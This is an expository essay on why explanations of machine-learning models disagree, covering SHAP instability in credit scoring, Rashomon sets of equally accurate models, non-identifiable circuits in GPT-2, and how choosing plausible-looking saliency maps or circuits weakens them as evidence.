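One loan applicant in the German credit data illustrates the problem. The transformer gave a 0.94 probability that this applicant was a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP put credit amount, existing credits and loan duration at the top. Another run, with the same model and applicant, put savings, checking account and credit history there, so the two top-three lists had nothing in common. The five runs together looked like this:

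| Feature | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. An applicant might try to borrow less after seeing only the first list, or save more after seeing only the second. This is an extreme case, since for the median applicant in the same data, three features were in the top three in at least four runs.

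Even the leading feature could change between runs, and it did so far more often on one credit dataset than on the other. With the transformer and a random background sample, two runs gave different leading features in 4.4% of comparisons on the German data and 42.9% on the larger dataset, Give Me Some Credit. For 67.7% of the 9,000 applicants tested in the larger dataset, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs.

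Hwang and colleagues also measured the numerical distance between attributions, and by that measure nearly all the runs looked stable. When several features score about the same, a small change in scores can reorder the list. Such a reordering is arguably the fault of the list, since ranking a score of 0.051 above one of 0.050 makes a distinction that the method cannot support. But the German case involved more than near-ties, because the score for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084.

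Even when a model makes a confident prediction, a second run may give different reasons for it. Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, feature rankings varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones in several types of model. The researchers suggest that the feature scores for these confident predictions may be small and close together, so that slight noise reorders them.

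More computation can reduce the noise. On Give Me Some Credit, when the researchers increased the background sample from 100 cases to 1,600, the share of comparisons with a different top three fell from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using the whole training set as background reduced the disagreement to zero after rounding. That dataset has only 313 training cases and eight features, so the software could try every combination of features. On Give Me Some Credit, one set of explanations with 100 background cases took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, and using 1,600 would require about 16 times as many evaluations of the model.

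Captum, a widely used explanation library, defaults to 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 50 for LIME. Müller and colleagues found that these defaults were too low for many of the models they tested. The number needed also varied between models trained on the same data, so a setting checked for one model may be too low for its replacement.

### The background sample as part of the question

It would be tempting to treat the background sample as nothing but a source of noise. The opacity-or-marker model shows why that is a mistake. When SHAP fills in missing cues from a collection of real films, the starting output is the share of those films that set off the alarm. Adding either cue brings the output to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. Each cue's Shapley value is therefore half the share of background films that have neither cue:

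score of each cue = (share of background films with neither cue) / 2

In a general clinic where 80% of films have neither cue, the opacity and the marker each score 0.40. In a chest ward where only 10% have neither, they each score 0.05. The model and the patient's film are the same in both cases, and both results are exact. The scores differ because they compare the patient with different groups, and most people in the chest ward already trigger the alarm.

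Random sampling also adds noise to the score. If the clinic draws 100 films at random and 76 have neither cue, the score is 0.38. If 84 have neither, it is 0.42. A larger sample would bring both scores closer to 0.40, but it would not remove the gap between 0.40 and 0.05, because 0.05 is the correct score for a different comparison.

Hwang and colleagues found this distinction when they tested k-means, a popular way of stabilising SHAP that replaces the background sample with a small number of typical cases. Repeated runs agreed much more closely with k-means. The researchers then compared these explanations with ones that used the whole training set as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with k-means, but in only 6% with random samples. The k-means runs agreed with one another because they all used nearly the same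 background, which differed from the full training set. This doesn't make them wrong, because a user may have reasons to compare an applicant with a few typical borrowers. But anyone who chose k-means just to get consistent results would have changed the comparison without noticing.

### Different models that are equally accurate

Suppose that in the training data, the marker appears on exactly the films that show an opacity. Three models would then make no mistakes on these films. The first uses only the opacity, the second uses only the marker, and the third accepts either cue. For a film with both cues, the Shapley values of the opacity and the marker, with a baseline of 0, are (1, 0) for the first model, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for the third. Each attribution is faithful to its own model, so there is no single correct explanation of "why the data suggest pneumonia."

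The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers call a group of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, and usually define it by a tolerance ε:

Rashomon set = all models f with loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε

The loss measures how badly a model performs. Nobody can list every neural network whose loss is close to the lowest, so researchers train many networks and keep those that perform about as well as the best one.

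Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, compared explanations across models for credit and insurance. They formed one group of models by training 100 networks with identical settings and different random seeds. They formed a second by training 1,224 models of several types and settings and keeping the best 3%. They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people, using the same samples for every model so that noise in the explanation method could not cause differences between the models' explanations.

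The table shows how often two models' explanations differed for the same applicant. The top three differ if either the features or the directions of their effects are different. A reversal means that at least one feature in either top three counted for the applicant in one explanation and against them in the other.

| Dataset | Top three differ, seeds only | Top three differ, best 3% | Reversal, seeds only | Reversal, best 3% |
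|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Car insurance claims | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

Reversals are the more serious problem. They were rare when only the seed varied but much more common among models of different types and settings, which are the kind a company chooses between when it picks one model from a list of good candidates. Changes in the top three features were common in both groups, but this measure is strict because replacing a single feature counts as a change.

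Brunet and colleagues work out when reversals can happen in a linear model. There, the Shapley value of feature k is its weight θₖ times the person's value xₖ, so the sign can flip only if the weight changes sign within the group of near-best models. For a feature that is independent of the others, the possible weights lie in an interval centred on the best model's weight:

width of interval = 2 × √(ε / (vₖ + α))

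Here vₖ is the average squared value of the feature and α is the training penalty on large weights. If ε is 0.01 and vₖ + α is 1, the width is 0.2. A feature whose weight is 0.08 in the best model could have any weight between −0.02 and 0.18 in a model that performs almost as well. Correlation between features widens the interval, because a model can put less weight on one and more on the other with little change in its predictions. In the pneumonia data, the marker and opacity always appear together, so there is no basis in the data for preferring either.

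Models that agree on a prediction do not reliably agree on the reasons for it. On two of three datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' collective uncertainty about a person and how much their explanations differed. On the third, Give Me Some Credit, the relationship was weak to moderate, with more consistent explanations where the models agreed more. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) looks only at cases where models make the same prediction, and reports that tree-based and linear models can still lead to different advice about how to change the outcome.

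Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tried to find out which random choices in training cause the differences. They trained groups of 100 networks, varying one thing at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They used three tabular datasets and two sets of small images. For each pair of models that performed about equally well, they measured how many of the highest-scoring features the two attributions shared on inputs that both models gave the same label.

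On the tabular data, models that started from different weights generally shared fewer top features than models that differed only in data order or dropout. On the images, the effects of initial weights, data order and dropout were more similar. The researchers suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic visual features whatever their initial weights, but they used one type of network for tables and another for images, so they cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the data. For radiology, the result is therefore only a hint that heat maps might change less after retraining than explanations of tabular predictions do.

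A larger group of equally accurate models did not necessarily show more disagreement in its attributions. Different initial weights often produced fewer models within the accuracy tolerance, but those models' attributions differed more. Apicella and colleagues also caution that low overlap between two models' attributions is not conclusive evidence that the models compute differently. Attributions list the inputs that mattered, but learning how each model used them would require studying its internal components.

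Choosing a simpler type of model does not remove the problem. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 tree-based models to predict a car's actions in real driving scenes, and all of them performed within two percentage points of the best. The researchers considered these models interpretable because a person can inspect their rules. They still found significant disagreement over which features mattered, both among these models and among 32 more complex neural networks.

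Brunet and colleagues point out that variation in explanations between models may be a sign of their fidelity. If two models respond to different cues, a method that gave both the same attribution would hide a real difference. But the variation undermines any claim that goes beyond one trained model. A hospital that retrains its classifier every few months cannot assume that last year's heat maps, however faithful, describe its current model. A researcher who finds that one network relies on a certain part of the lung has learned something about that network, but not necessarily about the disease.

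### If readers interpreted every method correctly

Some researchers think that much of this disagreement is harmless. Sarpong and Commey argue that methods that compute different quantities should not be expected to agree, just as a patient's pulse and temperature are not expected to be the same number. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their baselines and their ways of filling in missing features, and then measuring the approximation error of each against a run with more computation. Researchers should report a substantive disagreement only if all of this matches. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) also attributes disagreement to the methods' different mathematical aims, and concludes that claims about stability should name the method.

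By this standard, much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured would not count as disagreement, since their methods compute different things. The opacity-or-marker model also supports the argument. Removing one cue at a time gives each cue a score of zero, while Shapley values give each a half. Although these results look contradictory, together they show that either cue is enough, which neither method shows alone. A reader who understood both results would learn more about the model than one whose methods always agreed.

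The argument assumes that readers know what each method computes, and there is little sign that most do. Participants in the study by Krishna and colleagues had a summary of every method and links to the original papers, yet many still chose by publication date, habit or intuition. A radiologist usually sees one heat map, without being told its baseline or the comparison behind it. A blank corner in a gradient map means that a tiny change there would not move the output, but most people would take it to mean that the marker didn't matter, which is false in the example.

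Reading an explanation correctly also doesn't resolve disagreement between reruns. Two SHAP runs with the same model, settings and intended background estimate the same quantity, so when their top features differ, at least one is misleading about it. Sarpong and Commey accept this and treat such variation as a fault in the method. Correct reading also doesn't help an applicant who gets one set of reasons from today's model and another from an equally accurate replacement. Both sets may be true, but the applicant could spend months acting on reasons that no longer affect the decision.

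Even for a single model and a method without noise, someone has to decide which quantity matters. A hospital worried about its marker needs to know whether the marker raises the alarm when the lungs are healthy. In the example, this is the value of f(0, 1), which no attribution in the table gives directly. The hospital would do better to choose that question before anyone sees which map looks most sensible.

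## Whether studying a model's internals gives a single explanation

Attributions score a model's inputs, so when they conflict, a natural next step is to study what happens between the input and the output. Researchers can record every intermediate number in a network, change any of them and run the model again. If a network has one mechanism for a task, researchers should be able to find it with such experiments, whichever inputs the saliency maps highlight.

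Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internals, and most of the work discussed here concerns language models. It usually produces a circuit, a subset of a network's internal components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour.

### How researchers find a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model. They first chose a behaviour narrow enough to measure. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the gap between the two scores measures how strongly it favours one name.

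The next step is to disable or replace internal parts and measure how that gap changes. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The head could then still indicate that there was a name at some position, but not which name. Setting the output to zero is cruder, because later parts may rely on its usual value.

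They kept the heads that affected the gap most, then traced back to the heads that fed into those. This gave 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

Finally, they replaced everything outside the circuit and checked whether the circuit still completed the sentences. They wanted it to perform as well as the whole model, include every component the model uses for the task, and include nothing irrelevant. The circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler one but failed the hardest tests. Researchers call the first criterion faithfulness, but it is weaker than faithfulness in a saliency map, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without being what the whole model relies on.

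Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. Disabling a component can therefore change how the rest of the model works.

Software now automates much of the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC, which treats the model as a graph whose edges carry signals between components. For each edge, ACDC replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted input and deletes the edge if the output stays close enough to the original model's. Researchers still have to choose how to corrupt the input, how to measure closeness and where to set the threshold.

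### When several circuits fit equally well

An explanation is non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a researcher disables one node, the other still reproduces the output perfectly. "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" therefore all fit the evidence. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves "A alone" and "B alone", and there is no basis for choosing between them because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

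Another experiment shows which circuit is correct. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. This worked because the researchers knew which experiments would separate the candidates. In a large network, a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, and finding the right experiments is an open problem.

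Extra assumptions can also narrow the candidate explanations. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* studies directions that researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behaviour. Many directions work almost equally well, but a unique one can be recovered under assumptions such as sparsity, and it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria guarantee a single explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. In a network that computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found 85 circuits that reproduced this behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 possible readings as a series of logical steps. None of their networks had exactly one circuit-level interpretation.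 Starting from a candidate algorithm and searching for the parts that implement it did not guarantee a single answer either.

Noise or missing data are unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers had complete access to each network and checked every candidate. The numbers may differ in large models, but the example shows that a behaviour can have more than one circuit-level explanation.

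Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. For someone who only wants to predict or steer a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be enough. But an explanation can work on the cases used to test it and fail elsewhere. For instance, a circuit that carried only the opacity would reproduce the pneumonia alarm on every film with both the opacity and the marker, but miss it on films with only the marker.

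### The dead salmon and four ways to go wrong

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, signals in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. The scanner measures many small regions at once, so some will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

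*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. A simple classifier that read the network's internal values could still predict whether a film review was positive more accurately than guessing. With the trained BERT, the classifier also beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer gave significantly better results than the random networks, so much of what the classifier seemed to find did not depend on BERT's training.

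The paper separates four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, seed or settings, or chance findings go uncorrected | Two SHAP runs rank different features first for the same applicant |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | One fixed score per cue cannot describe an alarm that either cue can trigger |
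| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A alone and B alone both reproduce the output |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The evidence concerns something other than what the researcher claims | A classifier can read sentiment from a network, so the researcher claims that the network uses it |

The original salmon result was mainly a case of estimation error, which standard statistics can address. Comparisons with random networks can expose many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to fix because collecting more of the same evidence does not rule out any of the candidate explanations, which is why the paper considers it the deepest of the four problems.

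### Alternative circuits in language models

Non-identifiability also appears in models trained on ordinary text. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 and the name-completion task. They searched for a subnetwork that could do the task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the correct name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in at least one of them. The researchers also found a subnetwork with three edges, and they could remove any one of the three and still find another subnetwork that worked.

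This shows that GPT-2 contains several subnetworks capable of the task, but it is weaker evidence that the intact model uses all of them. When the researchers removed the first subnetwork, 1,193 of the second one's 1,289 edges remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The second subnetwork evidently could not replace the first with the rest of the model's connections in place.

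Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question about who the main character is, and the model's answer changed to "Simba". These 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

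Across three small models, the full group of neurons changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of them, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two after seeing some of the data. Whether a group of neurons looks indispensable may depend partly on how close the model was to giving another answer.

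### One behaviour analysed 15,840 ways

EU law requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach decisions, and a company might submit a circuit as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) asked whether a second competent analyst would submit the same account after studying the same model with the same software but different defensible settings.

The study used GPT-2 small and the name-completion task, and varied seven choices:

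- the method for scoring edges
- the way of disabling them
- the way of corrupting the input
- the metric for evaluating a circuit
- the threshold for accepting one
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selected the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. The plan had 18,480 combinations of options, or specifications. One scoring method crashed because of a fault in the software library, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

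A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominated it and how widely it spread through the model. Nine different statements appeared:

| Statement | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four other statements | 9.0% |

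Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that gave statement c. If three analysts say "early" and one says "late", three of the six possible pairs disagree, so F is 50%. For the 7,561 specifications, F was 73.2%. The maximum with nine statements is about 89%, when all are equally common.

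47.9% of specifications placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers. Mahale regards the early and late claims as contradictory. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges.

But much of the contradiction comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, almost a third of the model's 32,491, and 60% of them were one of these two sizes. About 84% of the distributed circuits pointed to early layers, while 74% of the sparse ones pointed to late layers. Both descriptions could be true of the same model if the few strongest connections lie near the output and most of the weaker ones lie earlier.

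Mahale therefore measured how much disagreement remained after fixing various choices:

| Held fixed | Pairs that still disagreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Way of disabling edges | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

The last figure is the most informative because it compares only which layers dominate in circuits with the same number of edges. It shows much less disagreement than the headline figure, but two analysts would still name different layers more than a quarter of the time.

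When Mahale fixed the number of edges but kept the description of size in the statement, the average rate of disagreement was almost the same, at 27.5%. But the rate varied sharply with size. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges never disagreed with others of their size, while at every smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

The threshold also removed specifications unevenly, rejecting 0.3% of those that used one evaluation metric and 78% of those that used another. As a result, 52% of the surviving claims came from one of the four metrics. A more balanced mix might have given a different flip rate.

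### When the evidence is stable enough to file

Mahale proposes a criterion for deciding whether a claim based on a circuit is fit to file. The company first lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. It then runs the combinations, uses published code to turn the circuits into statements, and finds the share that gave the most common statement. The evidence is stable enough at a tolerance of α if:

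share of the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, which require shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The most common statement in the study reached 41.1%. A much vaguer statement, intended for people affected by a decision and with only two possible versions, reached 72.9%. Both statements missed all three thresholds.

A regulator could apply this criterion without deciding which settings are correct. But the company draws up the list, so it could raise the share by leaving out settings that give awkward results. The citations make it harder to add strange settings, but they don't ensure that the list is complete.

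A stable statement can also be uninformative. Mahale drew random sets of edges for comparison. Those with 1,000 or more edges touched every component in the model, so they all produced the same statement. They would have passed the criterion perfectly without explaining how GPT-2 completes names. The criterion can show that a claim depends too much on the analyst's choices, but a claim that passes still needs other evidence.

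### Whether different circuits do the same computation

In Mahale's results, circuit discovery was more consistent than chance when circuits of equal size were compared. Among these, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits yielded different statements, compared with 42.3% of pairs of random circuits. Without controlling for size, the random circuits looked more stable, but only because all the large ones yielded the same statement.

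A stronger objection is that different circuits may describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in a copying task. A model was given a sequence of unrelated tokens (words or pieces of words), then the start of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next token. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, changing how common the tokens were but not the task.

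The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, circuits shared on average about 38% of their edges with others from the same frequency group and about 37% with those from different groups. Yet they generally worked on each other's inputs. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. However, circuits found with common tokens in the largest model reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones, which the researchers attribute to the smaller size of those circuits. Their method did detect the difference in networks trained to use two different mechanisms.

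If the same is true of GPT-2, much of the disagreement in Mahale's study might come from which of several interchangeable circuits the software happened to select. Mahale tested this by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

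This answer is weaker than it looks. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%. If the test was a choice between two names, circuits with 51% accuracy did little better than chance, so there is no reason to expect two of them to succeed on the same sentences. The most accurate circuits agreed on 92% of sentences and made few errors to compare. But each of Makou and colleagues' circuits in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, so their explanation remains possible for circuits that perform well. The poor circuits also suggest that a circuit can pass with settings taken from published work and still barely reproduce the behaviour.

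Other studies give mixed evidence about stability. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to change a model's behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, two random samples of examples gave circuits that shared 58% of their edges for sycophancy and 77% for toxic text, and using either sample changed the behaviour by nearly the same amount. This test varied only the examples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tested three tasks on three types of model and found that small changes to the data or analysis often produced substantially different circuits.

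Mahale's percentages apply to one small model and one task. When the paper appeared in August 2026, Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m but had not yet done so. It is hard to guess whether larger models would show more or less disagreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that larger models take much more work to analyse, partly because the relevant computations may be spread across many components.

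### When two interpretations count as equivalent

Claiming that two circuits do the same computation requires a definition of "the same". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Under this definition, two descriptions could use different words, or describe different-looking circuits, and still count as one interpretation.

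Congruity is an approximate test, because nobody can list every model that fits an interpretation. It creates variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0. If the variant and the other model are each closer half the time, the score is 1, because the test cannot distinguish the two models.

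Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Scores averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, and 0.43 among the sorting networks. On name completion, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This matched earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families.

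The test can show that two models probably share an interpretation, but not what that interpretation is. It also requires a circuit that has already been identified. For name completion, Sun and Toneva altered components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit. If a model contains several working circuits, as GPT-2 appears to, some of those components may belong to another one, and altering them could change the interpretation the test is supposed to preserve.

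## How choosing the explanation that looks right weakens it as evidence

A reviewer who can get several attributions or circuits from one model has to decide which to believe, and Krishna and colleagues found that many people go by intuition. The reviewer's expectations determine which explanations look right, and when there are several candidates, at least one is likely to match them. A map picked out of five because it looks right is therefore weaker evidence about the model than the same map would be if it were the only one made.

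### Picking one map out of five

Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Suppose the pneumonia classifier either is sound, meaning that it responds to disease in the lungs, or relies on the hospital's marker. A sound model yields a sensible-looking map with probability 0.8, and a shortcut model yields one with probability 0.3. The reviewer starts with even odds, settles on one method in advance and makes one map, which looks sensible. By Bayes' rule:

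belief in the sound model = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the reviewer may try five methods and keep any sensible map. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding at least one sensible map is one minus the chance that all five fail:

sound model: 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

shortcut model: 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

belief in the sound model = 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.83) ≈ 0.55

A saliency map picked from several because it looks right is weaker evidence that the model uses sensible features than an identical map from a single method chosen in advance. When there are several maps to pick from, at least one will usually look sensible even if the model relies on a shortcut.

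Most of the information is in the maps that the reviewer put aside, as the same invented numbers show:

| What the reviewer takes into account | Belief in the sound model |
|---|---|
| One map, chosen in advance, looks sensible | 0.73 |
| At least one of five looks sensible | 0.55 |
| All five look sensible | 0.99 |
| Exactly three of five look sensible | 0.61 |
| Exactly one of five looks sensible | 0.02 |

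A reviewer who counts the one good saliency map out of five in the model's favour and forgets the other four is ignoring strong evidence against the model.

Real methods are correlated, so choosing among them weakens the evidence less than choosing among independent ones. The gradient and SmoothGrad often highlight the same features, so trying both gives little more choice than trying one. If all five methods always agreed, five maps would be equivalent to one and belief would stay at 0.73. If they varied only as much as two independent methods, belief would be 0.65. But a reviewer can also change the baseline, the network layer or the random seed, so there may be far more than five candidates.

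The 0.8 and the 0.3 depend partly on what the reviewer accepts as sensible. A reviewer who hopes the model is sound may let borderline maps pass. If that raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.6, a single map chosen in advance increases belief that the model is sound only to 0.60. The best of five leaves it at 0.50, so the reviewer has learned practically nothing from a map that looks convincing.

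*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) looked for a similar effect in real maps, using 16 explanation methods on models that graded brain tumours from MRI scans. It measured plausibility as the share of the highlighted area that fell inside the tumour outline, and counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility was much higher than the probability the model gave to the correct grade. Methods' average plausibility correlated strongly with how many misleading explanations they produced. This partly follows from the definition, because all 16 methods explained the same predictions, and a method that puts more of its highlighting inside the tumour will tend to do so for wrong predictions as well. That tendency is also the practical danger of choosing a method because its maps look right.

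### Hopeful reviewers

People can select an explanation this way in good faith. A radiologist who expects the model to be good sees an odd map, assumes that the explanation method has failed, and tries another. Once a map looks sensible, the radiologist sees no reason to continue. The claim that this misleads reviewers rests mainly on argument. No experiment seems to have given people several maps of a model known to use a shortcut, let some of them choose, and compared their beliefs with those of people who received one map at random.

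The available evidence covers only parts of this process. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* reports that its researchers caught themselves favouring maps that matched their own choices and were "disappointed and frustrated" by the others. People who feel that way have a motive to try another method. The study's participants rated maps drawn by humans above those from integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. This fits the idea that people compare maps with what they expect, although the participants did not choose which map to rely on.

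*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reanalyses the neurosurgeons' ratings of how closely each map matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 in the 649 decisions where the doctor's final answer agreed with the model, and 3.82 in the 95 where it did not. The difference remained after adjusting for how easy each scan was, and the paper concludes that plausible maps make doctors more likely to agree with the model. But doctors who already agree with a prediction may also find its map more convincing for that reason, and adjusting for easy scans does not rule this out.

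Researchers are prone to this too. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* surveyed work on game-playing agents and found that people assumed bright regions stood for concepts such as "ball" or "paddle", and that relations between the regions stood for behaviour such as aiming. It warns that researchers' expectations strongly influence which of these links they see.

Data analysis is a closer parallel to choosing among methods, because analysts also have many defensible options. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and the same question and data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, matching their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies. Miao and colleagues argue that the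 main problem is often selective exploration and reporting, not faulty analysis. Nobody has shown that the same holds for saliency maps, but a reviewer who tries one respectable method after another can select among results in a similar way.

### Developers who stop once a map looks right

A developer who keeps adjusting an explanation until it looks right, then puts that version in the paper, may not think of this as a stopping rule. But how strongly the final map supports the model depends heavily on when the developer stopped. With the invented numbers from before, if the first map looks sensible, belief that the model is sound is 0.73. If the first fails and the second looks sensible, belief falls to 0.43, below where it started, because a shortcut model is more likely to produce this sequence (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) than a sound one (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). If only the third looks sensible, belief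 is 0.18. Readers who see just the final map can't tell these cases apart.

The developer might instead use the same method throughout and change the model, discarding each model whose map looks odd and keeping the first with a sensible map. Belief in that model can still reach 0.73, because the developer made only one map of it. But the discarded models also matter, because they came from the same training data. If four in a row relied on the marker, the shortcut is evidently easy to learn, and the developer should start from lower odds for the fifth.

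Even so, a search through many models can often find some that support a chosen story about what matters in the data. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *X-Hacking*, named after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. On each of 23 datasets, they trained a standard model and noted which feature had the highest SHAP scores. They then spent an hour running software that automatically tries many kinds of model and settings, and looked only at the models that were more accurate than the standard one. None of these models ranked the feature outside the top three for about a third of the datasets, while nearly all of them ranked it outside the top three for a similar share.

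Next they changed the software to search for high accuracy and a low score for the chosen feature at the same time. On 15 of the 23 datasets, it found a model that was accurate enough and ranked the feature outside the top three, and on 14 of those it took less than six minutes. A longer search covered 92 features and failed to do this for 20 of them in 12 hours.

Sharma and colleagues argue that an analyst can change the scores this way without losing accuracy only if some features carry overlapping information, as the opacity and the marker do. On heart disease data, they found accurate models in which greater height lowered the predicted risk of disease, others in which it raised the risk, and others with no clear trend. An analyst could publish any of these models with a perfectly faithful explanation.

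Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. They suggest that a reviewer with the data could run a similar search and check whether the published score is unusual among the models it finds.

The practice of choosing explanations because they look right is easier to document among the people who design explanation methods. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* draws on a review of 312 papers that introduced new methods. Of the 181 that evaluated their method quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Even a radiologist who makes only one map with a popular method may therefore be looking at the result of selection, because the method may be popular because its maps looked right to its designers.

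### Providers who hide an unwelcome explanation

A provider that must justify its decisions has a reason to prefer persuasive explanations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is best seen as an incentive of the explainer, and calls pursuing it in AI explanations an ethical issue. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, misleading explanations increased the trust of 47 law students in an unfair model for bail decisions.

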